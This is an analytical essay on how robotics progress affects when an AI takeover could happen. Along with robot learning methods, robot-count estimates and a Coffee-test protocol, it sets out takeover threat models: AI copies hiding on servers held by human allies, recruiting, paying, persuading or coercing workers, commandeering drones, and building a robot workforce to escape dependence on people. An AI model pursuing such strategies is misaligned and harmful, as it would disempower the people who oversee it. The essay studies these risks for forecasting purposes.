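# General-purpose robots, the Coffee test and the timing of AI takeover

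## What the question asks

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over people against their will, and people cannot reverse it. Forecasts of when this might happen, if it happens at all, are based mostly on how fast AI systems are improving at writing code, planning, persuading and doing research. Robots are relevant because this software depends on physical infrastructure that people still operate. Workers repair power lines and maintain power stations, technicians keep chip factories running, and armies consist mainly of human soldiers. Even AI systems that could outwit every government would eventually lose power if repair crews stopped working.

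Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spelled out this dependence at the start of 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She asks what would make a population of AI systems self-sufficient, meaning able to keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. To avoid shutting down, the AIs would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power sources to run them. A self-sustaining robot workforce is a stock of robots large enough to do all this work without human labour. If AI systems killed everyone before they had such a workforce, or some more exotic technology that did the same job, they would also cause their own shutdown.

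But extinction is only one form of takeover. Cotra also finds it plausible that AI systems could seize and keep control while people went on doing key physical jobs. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs need not be much smarter than people, provided they come to outnumber people and control more resources. So how much robots matter to the timing depends on the kind of takeover. They are close to a requirement for extinction, but they may only help with a takeover that leaves people alive and working, and it is much less clear how much they would help.

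The number of people who sustain today's AI systems is uncertain. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that it is tens of millions, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count properly. Official statistics help only a little. The energy sector employed 76 million people in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy employment has surged, but growing skills shortages threaten future momentum* (2025), but most of them supply homes, vehicles and ordinary industry, and data centres use a small part of what they produce. The trend is more informative, since the IEA found that the electricity sector added 3.9 million jobs in five years and that skilled workers were scarce. This is evidence against the idea that machines are already taking over the work.

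A general-purpose robot can do many different manual tasks in places nobody set up for it. It could be a humanoid, which has a roughly human body plan, or a wheeled base with two arms, if it can do the work. The roboticist Ryan Julian, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming*, counts a machine as a robot if it has to sense, reason and act in a way that takes some intelligence. By that standard, a dishwasher is an appliance and a robot vacuum cleaner is a robot, though not a general-purpose one.

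### Three dates

"When will robots be able to do this?" has at least three answers, and people who argue about robots often have different ones in mind.

The earliest date is the day on which some robot does a task once, such as picking up a mug, perhaps in a laboratory, perhaps on the twentieth attempt. A video is enough to establish that. The capability date comes later, when some robot can do a stated range of work at a stated reliability. In practice the standard also has to include cost, because a robot that costs more to run and repair than its work is worth will stay in the laboratory. The last date is when the robot stock, the number of working robots in existence, is large enough for the purpose at issue.

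Getting a robot from doing a task once to doing it reliably can take years. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of warehouse arms that pick objects out of bins. In 2015 a research team got an arm to grasp successfully 80% of the time after 700 hours of practice. Companies later raised the figure to 99%, then found the step to 99.99% almost as difficult. That last step greatly reduces downtime. If an arm makes one pick every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, at 99% it fails 3.6 times an hour. Knuhtsen and colleagues give an average recovery time of about six minutes for early systems, so the arm would stand idle for nearly 22 minutes for every hour it works. At 99.99% it would lose about 13 seconds, and this hundredfold difference would be the same at any picking speed.

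Reliability also covers the robot's own body. Lee says a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. His favourite evidence is the Starship sidewalk robot, a box on wheels that delivers lunch at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, it seemed to him ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still far from everywhere, and he cannot say exactly why.

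Cotra replies that the dates may overlap. Manufacturers already build humanoids by the thousands or tens of thousands, although the robots are not yet very useful. If they mainly lack a good enough controller, better software could make the existing bodies useful, so the stock would start to build before the capability date. If the bodies themselves are inadequate, most of today's production doesn't add to that stock, and the buildup has barely started. Their forecasts differ accordingly. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty and puts his median at fifty. Lee's delivery robots are good evidence that deployment can be slow for ordinary commercial reasons, but weaker evidence about a period in which AI systems, or governments and firms racing each other, pushed for robots despite thin margins.

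### Three ways to pick up a mug

It is easier to judge whether the controller or the body is the problem if you know roughly how a robot decides what to do with its arm. Robots commonly make that decision in one of three ways.

A scripted factory arm makes no decisions. It moves through stored positions to grip and lift a mug that a fixture holds in the same spot each time. If somebody puts the mug five centimetres to the left, the gripper closes on air and the program carries on. It would also carry on with a person in the way, which is one reason such arms work inside fenced cells. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that installing a new system of this kind in an existing car factory can cost four to six times as much as the robots themselves, because engineers have to arrange everything around the arm to suit it. Such systems can still be very productive. A representative of the robot maker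 FANUC described a factory in Japan where robots build a new robot every 80 seconds. But this requires a perfectly controlled building, and pipes can burst in too many places for engineers to install a fixture in each.

Teleoperation, the remote control of a robot by a person, removes the need for a fixture. The operator sees the mug through the robot's cameras, notices if it has moved, and guides the robot's hand to the handle. Because a person does all the perceiving and judging, a teleoperated robot saves no human attention, although it can spare someone a journey or a danger. Videos of teleoperated robots can still show what the hardware is capable of. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that today's hardware is already very capable with a human brain in charge.

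An autonomous robot acts without a person steering it or a fixed script setting its movements. Developers now usually build one with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the model as a policy π(A | o), where o is what the robot observes (its camera images, the instruction in words, and its current joint positions) and A is a "chunk", a short sequence of future actions.

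The set-up in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) illustrates this in numbers. A two-armed robot had to pick up named objects from a table. If one of the objects were a mug, the test would go as follows.

1. One camera above the table and one on each wrist take pictures, and software shrinks each to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. The model receives the three pictures, the instruction to pick up the mug with the right arm, and 14 numbers for the robot's current pose: six joint angles and a gripper opening for each arm.
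3. It produces target values for those same 14 quantities over the next 25 steps, 350 numbers in all.
4. The motors drive the joints towards the targets, one step after another.
5. The cameras take new pictures and the cycle repeats.

If the mug has moved, the new pictures show where it is now, and the next chunk can redirect the arm. Nobody specified in advance where the mug would be or what mugs look like.

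The robot's knowledge of mugs comes from two stages of training. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web pictures and text what many things look like and are called. They then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Google DeepMind's RT-2, which in 2023 became the first model to be called a vision-language-action model, expressed movements as text, so a network built to produce words could produce motion with little change. Most of the recordings come from teleoperation, so the human operators who compete with autonomous robots also help train them. Kadam and Parsa put the robot data for π0, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence, at about 10,000 hours.

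Large networks are slow, but a robot needs fast corrections to keep its balance. RT-2 could issue only one to three commands a second. Issuing commands in chunks helps, because the arm can carry out one chunk while the model computes the next. Another remedy is to split the network, as Figure did in *Helix*, which it announced for its humanoids in 2025. A large vision-language part interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and a much smaller part turns its output into movements of the fingers, wrists, torso and head 200 times a second. Figure claims that robots with Helix can pick up almost any small household object after training on about 500 hours of teleoperated data. The announcement gives no success rate, so it is evidence for the earliest of the three dates but only weak evidence about the capability date.

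The same split determines how much of a robot's computing could be done remotely. Julian says that a walking robot may have ten milliseconds to place its foot, which is too little time to consult a distant server. A decision that can wait a second can probably go over the network. Daniel Kokotajlo, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre controlling today's robots as they weld and build. If Julian's figures are right, those systems could plan the weld, but a computer on board would still have to keep the robot upright. Such a robot would count as autonomous in the sense that matters for takeover, because no person would be steering it.

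Autonomy also comes in degrees. As Julian understands it, when a Waymo self-driving car meets a situation it can't handle, it pulls over on its own and calls a support centre, where a person tells it roughly what to do next without driving it. A fleet of these cars still needs a small number of people to support it.

Vision-language-action models are known to be weak at tasks that depend on touch. They mostly learn to move between positions, which can be enough to pick up a mug, but opening a stiff bottle depends on how hard the hand pushes and how much the bottle resists. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that much of the information needed for controlling force is absent from videos and human demonstrations. Robots often compensate by moving slowly, but Kuindersma does not think that will make them generally useful. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics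 textbook, thinks the whole approach is doomed. Kuindersma's remark about force is compatible with Tedrake's about hardware. Together they suggest that Cotra is largely right to look first at the controller, and that more of the same training data may not be enough to fix it.

### Moravec's paradox

People are less surprised than they once were that a machine can write a legal brief and still fumble a bottle top. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could reach adult level at draughts or intelligence tests with comparative ease, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old remained difficult or impossible for them. Moravec's paradox is the general observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* gives the example of a coffee-making robot that can probably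 pour faster than a barista but would struggle to find an old, tepid cup somewhere in a room and reheat it.

The usual explanation, which is Moravec's own, is that evolution has been refining sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years. These skills are now extremely good and largely unconscious, so we mistake them for simple ones. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it feels hard because we are bad at it.

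Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, rejects both the paradox and the explanation in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He points out that nobody has tested the paradox, and that the pattern may come from which tasks researchers find interesting. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. If researchers leave those out, the remaining tasks will seem to show the paradox. He also thinks the paradox gives false comfort about robotics. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of what machines could not do until deep learning brought a sudden improvement around 2012.

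Predictions based on the paradox therefore deserve little trust in either direction. The paradox still describes the current state of robotics fairly well, but there is a less mysterious explanation than evolution. Language models could learn from enormous amounts of text on the web, whereas Kadam and Parsa note that robot learning has historically used datasets several orders of magnitude smaller. Robots' mistakes are also more serious, since a robot that knocks a cup off a table cannot undo it. If scarce data is the main obstacle, money and time can reduce it, and we can infer little from a billion years of evolution about how long that will take.

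### The order of the judgement

The first question is which physical tasks an AI takeover would require, because that determines how capable robots would need to be. The second is what robots can do now. One measure of this is the Coffee test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes and serves coffee. Robots' present ability is then a starting point for estimating when they will be able to do more. The number of robots comes last because it matters only if they can do the work.

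The last step is to compare those dates with AI timelines, the forecasts of when AI systems will have the skills to attempt a takeover. The two sets of dates are linked. Cotra's ten-year forecast assumes that AI systems will become much more intelligent while firms automate physical work. Better AI could produce capable robot controllers sooner, and perhaps the factories that build robots, but it could also make AI systems able to attempt a takeover without robots sooner.

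## Which physical tasks a takeover would need

AI systems that tried to take power would first have to overcome or get round everyone who could stop them. To stay in power, they would then need the power stations, cables and chips they run on to keep working for years. Many of the people who keep this equipment working today might carry on under new rulers because they had not noticed the change, needed the wages, feared the consequences of refusing, or relied on the same electricity themselves. AI systems could therefore conceivably take power without any robots and hold it for a long time with human labour. Machines would have to take over the work only if the AI systems were to do without people.

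### The case that robots can come later

Holden Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes starts with the number of AI copies that could run at once. Developers use far more computing power to train an AI system than to run one copy of it. Karnofsky takes cost estimates from an earlier report by Cotra and assumes that the first system able to match people at most intellectual work arrives around 2036. Under those assumptions, the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies would have no bodies, but each could do whatever a person can do from a computer at home.

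Copies of an AI system without a body could still earn money, recruit human allies and send commands to machines that accept them remotely. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* argues that because people already operate factories, drive cars and direct air traffic, a system with human skills could act on the world through the same equipment. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about AI systems without bodies for the same reason.

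Karnofsky grants that people could make things harder for the AI systems by switching off servers, but he expects a large population of AI systems to find servers that nobody would switch off, for instance because human allies officially owned the property. Such a population could fit into a fairly small space.

His argument assumes that the AI systems want to disempower people and coordinate with each other to do it, and he leaves the reasons for another occasion. He thinks that, by default, firms will already have put AI in charge of many vehicles and robots because it is profitable, and that the AI systems would later build their own factories and military equipment. He argues only that they would not need a robot workforce at the outset. Until they had one, human workers would keep the electricity on.

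Other writers rely more on superhuman intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In its online supplement, they ask what will happen when AI systems outperform people at scientific discovery, technological development, social manipulation and strategic planning. *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty*, a hostile review, criticises them for not analysing what machines can do. The criticism has some force for physical work. If a plan depends on a technology that nobody can yet describe, nobody can check how much labour it would take to build.

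Cotra takes a version of this path seriously. She can imagine superintelligent systems developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which could make AI self-sufficient without a large stock of ordinary robots. In her version, people and robots first do the laboratory research under the AI systems' direction, so this path still starts with physical work. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

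### People as hands

How much AI systems could achieve through people depends on how readily people would do what the systems asked. The most careful evidence comes from experiments on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation of about ten minutes. Some participants talked to Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. Compared with that group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

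In related experiments, the same researchers measured how far a conversation moved people's opinions on British policy. AI models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed and compared it with debaters who had received extra coaching. AI therefore seems to persuade largely by making more factual claims in the time available. The accuracy of those claims matters less than one would hope, because participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

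These results show that AI can persuade people to act, but giving part of a windfall to a well-known charity is a much smaller step than breaking the law or betraying an employer. The effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new donation decision about four and a half months later and detected no remaining influence from either the AI or the canvassers. The shift in political opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over a median of ten months. A takeover that relied on persuasion alone would probably have to keep persuading the same people. AI systems could do that cheaply, but nobody knows how well it would work on people who had come to distrust them.

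Paying people is simpler. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents (programs that can carry out a series of actions on a user's behalf) can hire people for physical errands, opened on 1 February 2026. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports nearly 600,000 registered workers. Some agents were soon placing orders. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes one that was helping to run a convention, noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more. An advertisement offered $30 an hour for counting pigeons in Washington.

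RentAHuman's sign-ups show that many people are willing, at least in principle, to work for a machine. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*, relaying figures from WIRED, reports 518,000 sign-ups by mid-February. Semafor mentions roughly 11,000 advertisements, which works out to about 47 people for each job. It is much less clear that the work gets done. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, reports that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles when the site claimed more than 70,000 workers. He also describes a $40 job collecting a parcel that drew 30 applicants and was still unfinished. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing.

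RentAHuman's founders seem to regard this as an early stage. In their company profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, they mention an AI-managed laundromat, and they are using such trials to learn how agents hire workers, spend money and recover when something goes wrong. Willing workers, then, do not seem to be scarce. It is harder to get reliable, coordinated work from strangers, especially when the work takes years of training, as it does in a chip factory.

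AI could supply some of the missing skill. Daniel Kokotajlo suggests in his interview with Rodriguez that superintelligent systems might coach unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones, as a step towards robots. Cotra describes something similar, with workers wearing cameras and earpieces while the AI tells them what to do. Lee, who is far more sceptical about robots than Cotra, agrees that this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he does not think workers would tolerate this arrangement, and he hopes they wouldn't.

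Some people would help an AI system without being paid or threatened. Coefficient Giving's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note from a philanthropic funder, cites several cases in which people came to believe that an AI system was sentient, grew attached to it and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes. But it mainly argues that the most dangerous physical actions today require several people to agree to them, so an isolated devotee could not carry them out alone.

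### The case that dependence on people is a barrier

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, led two colleagues in a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. Vermeer reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they found extinction would be very hard to bring about, but could not rule it out.

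Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, hide what it was doing for long enough while persuading people to help, and carry on without human support. The last requirement arises because some communities would survive the first catastrophe, so the AI would have to keep acting while the society that supplied its electricity fell apart. Of the four requirements, this one most clearly calls for robots, or for something else that can do their work.

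This is good evidence that physical dependence protects people from extinction, but Vermeer's team deliberately considered only extinction. They left out global catastrophes and the collapse of society, and they did not ask whether AI could rule over living people. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the study, addresses this gap. In the discussion beneath it, a defender of the reply argues that people would lose control before they went extinct, and that an AI that already ruled them could make them do the work it wanted and would have no reason to hurry.

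The reply is right that an AI in control could have people build its robots, which would make the remaining physical problems easier. But it does not explain how the AI would gain control, and RAND's second and third requirements make that step difficult. The AI also might not be able to take its time, because its chips would wear out and the people under its rule could organise against it. Whether delay helped the AI or its opponents would depend on how quickly the AI could reduce its need for people.

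Coefficient Giving goes further than RAND and argues that a takeover could last only if the AI were self-sufficient, because an AI that compromised the people who maintain it would undermine its own survival. It attributes this argument to Cotra, but her claim is weaker. She thinks AI systems could keep control while people continued to do key physical jobs. In Planned Obsolescence, she adds that AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what the systems need.

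Cotra's weaker claim is easier to defend. Governments have always depended on the labour of people who could in theory bring them down by stopping work, yet some very unpopular governments have lasted for decades. Workers would have one advantage against AI systems that subjects rarely have against a government, because the staff of a power grid can in principle disconnect a data centre without cutting off the homes around it. The AI systems' physical dependence on workers would therefore give people a chance to resist, but the workers would have to know which data centres to disconnect, agree to do it, and act before anyone stopped them.

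The chance would also shrink as automation spread. In her debate with Lee, Cotra argues that it matters a great deal whether AI systems depend on a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once they need only thousands or hundreds, coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough. On this view, the protection starts to weaken well before robots can do everything.

Lee doubts that the number could fall so far. He expects firms to automate 95–99% of many jobs and keep people for the remaining tasks, which are spread across the world. If a mine in Chile produces something essential, somebody has to be there when the machines get stuck. He also points to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up on the job and never write down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to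 restart the factories.

Cotra answers that developers could train AI systems on this know-how in advance, because automating the work would be profitable, or that the systems could become intelligent enough to learn it from textbooks and by trial and error. Either might work, but both would take time, and an AI that had already lost its human experts might not have much. Lee's thought experiment is therefore strong evidence of a barrier to running a chip industry without people, but it gives little reason to doubt a takeover that leaves the experts in their jobs.

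Lee wrote that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, suggests banning robots that can do such things, so that computers continue to need people. An effective ban would make it harder for AI systems to do without people, but it would do much less to stop them from taking power through people. It would also mean giving up whatever benefits the robots would have brought.

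### Armed force

Most of the physical work that AI systems depend on requires hands, but a drone can watch or attack people without them. The armed force that a takeover might use is therefore closer to being technically feasible than a robot that can repair a substation. Karnofsky observes in Cold Takes that if AI is used widely enough, it might already be operating many drones and other military equipment when a takeover begins. In that case, people would have given AI control of this equipment, perhaps years earlier and for ordinary military reasons.

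Drones still need people to charge or refuel them, load them and replace their broken parts. If AI systems seized a fleet without its ground crews, it would soon stop working. Drones also can't search a building, guard prisoners or work a checkpoint as a soldier can. The AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario might also win over a government and its army, in which case the soldiers could be human.

Coefficient Giving describes the most demanding case, an autonomous army that can reach remote islands, operate without human cooperation and maintain itself. It leaves open who is building military robots at scale and whether such an army would depend most on dexterity, long periods of independent operation, self-repair or the coordination of large groups. It also warns that robots far short of an army could cause a catastrophe. The absence of robot armies is therefore only weak evidence that AI systems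 could not take power, though it is better evidence that they could not yet hold territory by themselves.

Cotra expects armies to eventually stop relying on people altogether. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she uses "supremacy" for the stage at which people only get in the way across the whole chain of production behind AI, from mines and power plants to chips. She thinks machines that could outdo people at such varied physical work would also outdo them at practically any physical contest, including war. Every country would by then depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to. Supremacy lies well beyond bare self-sufficiency. But a government could automate much of its army long before then, so how much force AI systems could use depends on military policy as well as progress in robotics.

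### Who does the work now

The table lists five functions that AI systems depend on or might depend on. The last two columns are judgements about whether AI systems would need their own machines for each function.

| Function | Who does it now | What could replace them | Needed to take power? | Needed to keep power without people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Plant operators, line crews, engineers | Control software, plus general-purpose robots for plant and line repairs | No, as long as crews keep working | Yes, from the first day |
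| Chip making | Technicians and engineers, alongside heavily automated machines | More specialised automation, plus robots that can service the machines | No, existing chips would do | Yes, before the existing chips wear out |
| Mining | Machine operators, mechanics, drivers | Driverless machines, plus robots for breakdowns | No | Yes, once stocks run out |
| Repair of cables, buildings and servers | Technicians who travel to the fault | General-purpose robots | No, as long as technicians keep working | Yes, from the first day |
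| Armed force | Soldiers, police, drone crews | Drones and military robots | Perhaps, if human forces resist and the AI has no human allies | Yes while any people could resist, and perhaps against rival AI systems |

Every row involves repair. Lee guesses that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people largely because machines sometimes break. Repairs are hard to automate because each fault can be different and can occur in an awkward place, whereas a firm can design a production line around its robots. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do much of this varied work, after specialised machines have taken the easier tasks. Lee expects specialised machines to keep working beside people for a long time, because these machines cost less and are easier to repair.

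The functions also differ in urgency. An AI population that lost its human workers would need electricity and repairs at once, but it could run on its existing chips for a while and might get more work out of them by making its software more efficient. It could go even longer without new mines. It would therefore need fewer kinds of robot to survive the first few months than to survive for decades. But this only helps if the robots can build the missing industries before the old equipment fails.

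### How many robots that would take

A self-sustaining robot workforce has to supply as many hours of useful work as the people it replaces. This gives a simple estimate:

robots needed = (workers × 2,000 hours) / (robot hours a year × productivity)

Suppose that 10 million people sustain the AI systems and that each works full time, or 2,000 hours a year. Together they work 20 billion hours a year. If a robot works 5,000 hours a year but does half as much work per hour as a person, it does the equivalent of 2,500 hours of human work a year. Replacing the workers would therefore take 8 million robots.

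All of these inputs are assumptions, and 10 million workers is rather low compared with the tens of millions that Cotra and Lee guess. The table shows how changing one or more inputs affects the answer. Its highest worker count is the International Energy Agency's 76 million energy workers, which leaves out workers at chip factories and most other suppliers.

| Workers | Robot hours a year | Productivity | Robots needed |
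|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5,000 | 0.5 | 8 million |
| 1 million | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 million |
| 30 million | 5,000 | 0.5 | 24 million |
| 76 million | 5,000 | 0.5 | 61 million |
| 10 million | 2,000 | 0.5 | 20 million |
| 10 million | 5,000 | 0.25 | 16 million |
| 10 million | 7,000 | 1 | 2.9 million |

The assumption of 5,000 hours a year is generous by present standards, since it means nearly 14 hours of work every day, far more than Lee's imagined prototype could manage. Productivity also depends partly on a robot's surroundings. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. That would make the robots more productive without improving them, but the redesign would be a large job.

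The formula also leaves out the labour of making and mending the robots. Suppose that building and repairing each robot over its life takes the equivalent of 2,500 hours of human work, including the mining and the parts. If it lasts five years, that comes to 500 hours a year, a fifth of the work it does. Only four fifths is left for other tasks, so the AI systems would need 10 million robots instead of the 8 million the formula gives. If it lasts only 15 months, upkeep takes four fifths of its work and the total rises to 40 million. If it lasts one year, the robots would spend all their time replacing each other, and no number would be enough. These figures are also illustrative, but they show why Lee emphasises durability so much.

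Cotra's minimum, which she calls "adequacy" in Planned Obsolescence, is the point at which machines can first produce anything in a sector without human help, however slowly. A smaller AI population would need less electricity and fewer new chips, which lowers the estimate, but the savings would probably be uneven. Half as many data centres need roughly half the power, while even a tiny chip industry requires most of the same machines, materials and skills as a large one.

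Average productivity can also be high even when robots cannot do some tasks at all. Farm machines account for most of what a modern farm produces, and Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90% without them. Yet the tractors would sit idle if all the people disappeared. If robots could do 99% of the work of 10 million people, the remaining 1% would still require 100,000 full-time workers, and probably more because the tasks arise in so many different places. Adding robots does not help with that last 1% if they all fail at the same tasks.

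## How to run a Coffee test

### From a prediction to a test

In an interview published by PC World in July 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never". Charcoal Design's blog post *An Unachievable Goal?* (July 2007) quotes his reasons at length. He thought making coffee draws on 10 or 20 years of learning. A robot would have to walk up to a house, open the door, take a wrong turn, go back, find the kitchen and work out which object might be a coffee machine. In his view nobody could program all this, so a machine would have to learn it by watching people.

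The blogger answered that a person can find the kitchen in a strange house within seconds, and that programmers can build in skills that a child has to learn. Wozniak was closer to current practice on the second point, since developers now train vision-language-action models largely on recordings of robots steered by people. But robots' ability to learn from demonstrations is also the best reason to doubt his prediction of "never".

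J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist who has written on machine ethics, proposed the Coffee test in October 2009 at a University of Tennessee workshop. The researchers there wanted milestones on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad range of abilities that people have. Hall describes the procedure in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* and calls it the Wozniak test, although Wozniak did not propose a test himself. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which Hall wrote with eleven others, includes nearly the same text as one of seven scenarios for judging AGI.

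Some differences between the two texts matter for running the test. Hall called the task a pons asinorum, after an early theorem in Euclid that traditionally showed which beginners could follow geometry. Adams and colleagues went further and presented it as an equivalent of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Hall guessed that a ten-year-old who had practised in various homes for a week could make coffee in the vast majority of homes. The 2012 article states this as fact, though it cites no trial with children. It also requires the robot to find "local" supplies and equipment. That rules out building a coffee maker into the robot, a shortcut Hall had noticed.

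The common belief that Wozniak proposed the test probably comes from its name. Wozniak later added to the confusion by challenging inventors at a Chicago trade show to build a robot that could walk into his Silicon Valley house and brew a perfect cup of coffee (Weber, 2015, *What Does 'The Woz' Want?*). Hall had proposed the test more than five years earlier.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, gives a shorter version of the test in *What is AGI?* and credits it to Ben Goertzel and others. The robot has to go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee, which includes identifying the machine, working out its buttons and finding the coffee in a cabinet. Goertzel helped to organise the Tennessee workshop and co-wrote the 2012 article, so this version summarises the same idea. It leaves out the front door, the householder,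 the householder's taste and the serving, and it assumes the house has a coffee machine with buttons.

### The published protocol

In the 2012 version, a tester places the robot at the door of a typical house or apartment. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. The robot then has to:

1. find the bell or knocker, or simply knock;
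2. explain itself to the householder and enter once invited;
3. find the kitchen;
4. find the coffee and the equipment;
5. make coffee to the householder's taste;
6. serve it in another room.

The robot may ask the householder questions, and will need to ask how they take their coffee. Nobody may physically help the robot.

Adams and colleagues add further demands in a list of example tasks. The robot must not collide with people, walls, furniture or pets. If the householder points the way to the kitchen, it must understand whether to follow the gesture or the person. It must also respond sensibly if it has knocked on the wrong door, nobody is home, or the householder does not want it inside. If part of the equipment is missing, it must work out whether the rest will do. For example, a drip pot works without its top, but a percolator does not.

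A tester could not apply these extra demands in every home, because a robot cannot serve coffee when nobody is home, so separate trials would work better. For example, the tester could send the robot to ten wrong doors and count how often it apologised and left, or remove the lid from the coffee pot in a randomly chosen fifth of the homes.

The article leaves many other details open because it was meant to set out a roadmap, not a contest. But Adams and colleagues warn that unless researchers specify the system, the task and the environment well, they may produce a convincing demonstration that others find very hard to repeat. Their own description of the Coffee test has this weakness, because two honest teams could follow it and get very different results.

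### The choices left open

A company that chooses the test homes itself can avoid stairs, clutter and unusual kitchens, perhaps for good reasons such as safety. Volunteers are easier to find than a random sample, but their homes may be tidier or more modern. Hall later described the test, in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, as requiring a robot to make coffee in any randomly chosen home. Random selection is best if the result is meant to apply to homes in general. Some households will refuse, so the testers should report how many did. They should also decide in advance what to do about steps at the front door. If they exclude homes with steps because the robot has wheels, they can still learn a lot about how well it uses its hands, but the success rate will apply only to step-free homes.

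**Which coffee maker?** The simplest rule is to use whatever coffee maker the home has. This gives a realistic mixture, but a robot could do well mainly because many homes had pod machines, which need little more than a capsule, water, a cup and a press of a button. Filter coffee requires the robot to separate a paper filter from the stack, measure grounds and pour water into a narrow opening. A tester who cares most about manual skill could require half the homes to use filters or other manual methods. To estimate how a robot would do in ordinary homes, it is better to keep the natural mixture and report results for each method separately.

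Hall set no time limit. *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that an experienced person would need about seven minutes in an unfamiliar house, including milk and sugar. The prediction market Manifold allows 20 minutes. A tight limit would fail some slow robots that could still do useful work, especially if they could work at night. But with no limit, a robot could search every cupboard for hours and still pass. Twenty minutes seems a reasonable compromise. A robot that took the full 20 minutes would work at about 0.35 times the speed of the person in the LessWrong guess, which would be its productivity in the formula for the number of robots. The testers should therefore record the time as well as whether the robot met the limit. They could also easily check the seven-minute guess by having a person who had never seen the home make coffee there afterwards.

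**Which mistakes count?** *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) quotes a variant in which the robot may not make any mistakes. This is too strict if taken literally, because even a person will open the wrong cupboard in an unfamiliar home. Under the more useful standard in the LessWrong post, a mistake counts if it would make the work not worth automating. The robot could drop a spoon and pick it up, but it would fail if it broke a cup, flooded the worktop or left the hob on, since few people would keep a butler who regularly did any of these things. The testers need to write down such examples before the first trial, so that knowing whose robot made a mistake can't influence whether they count it.

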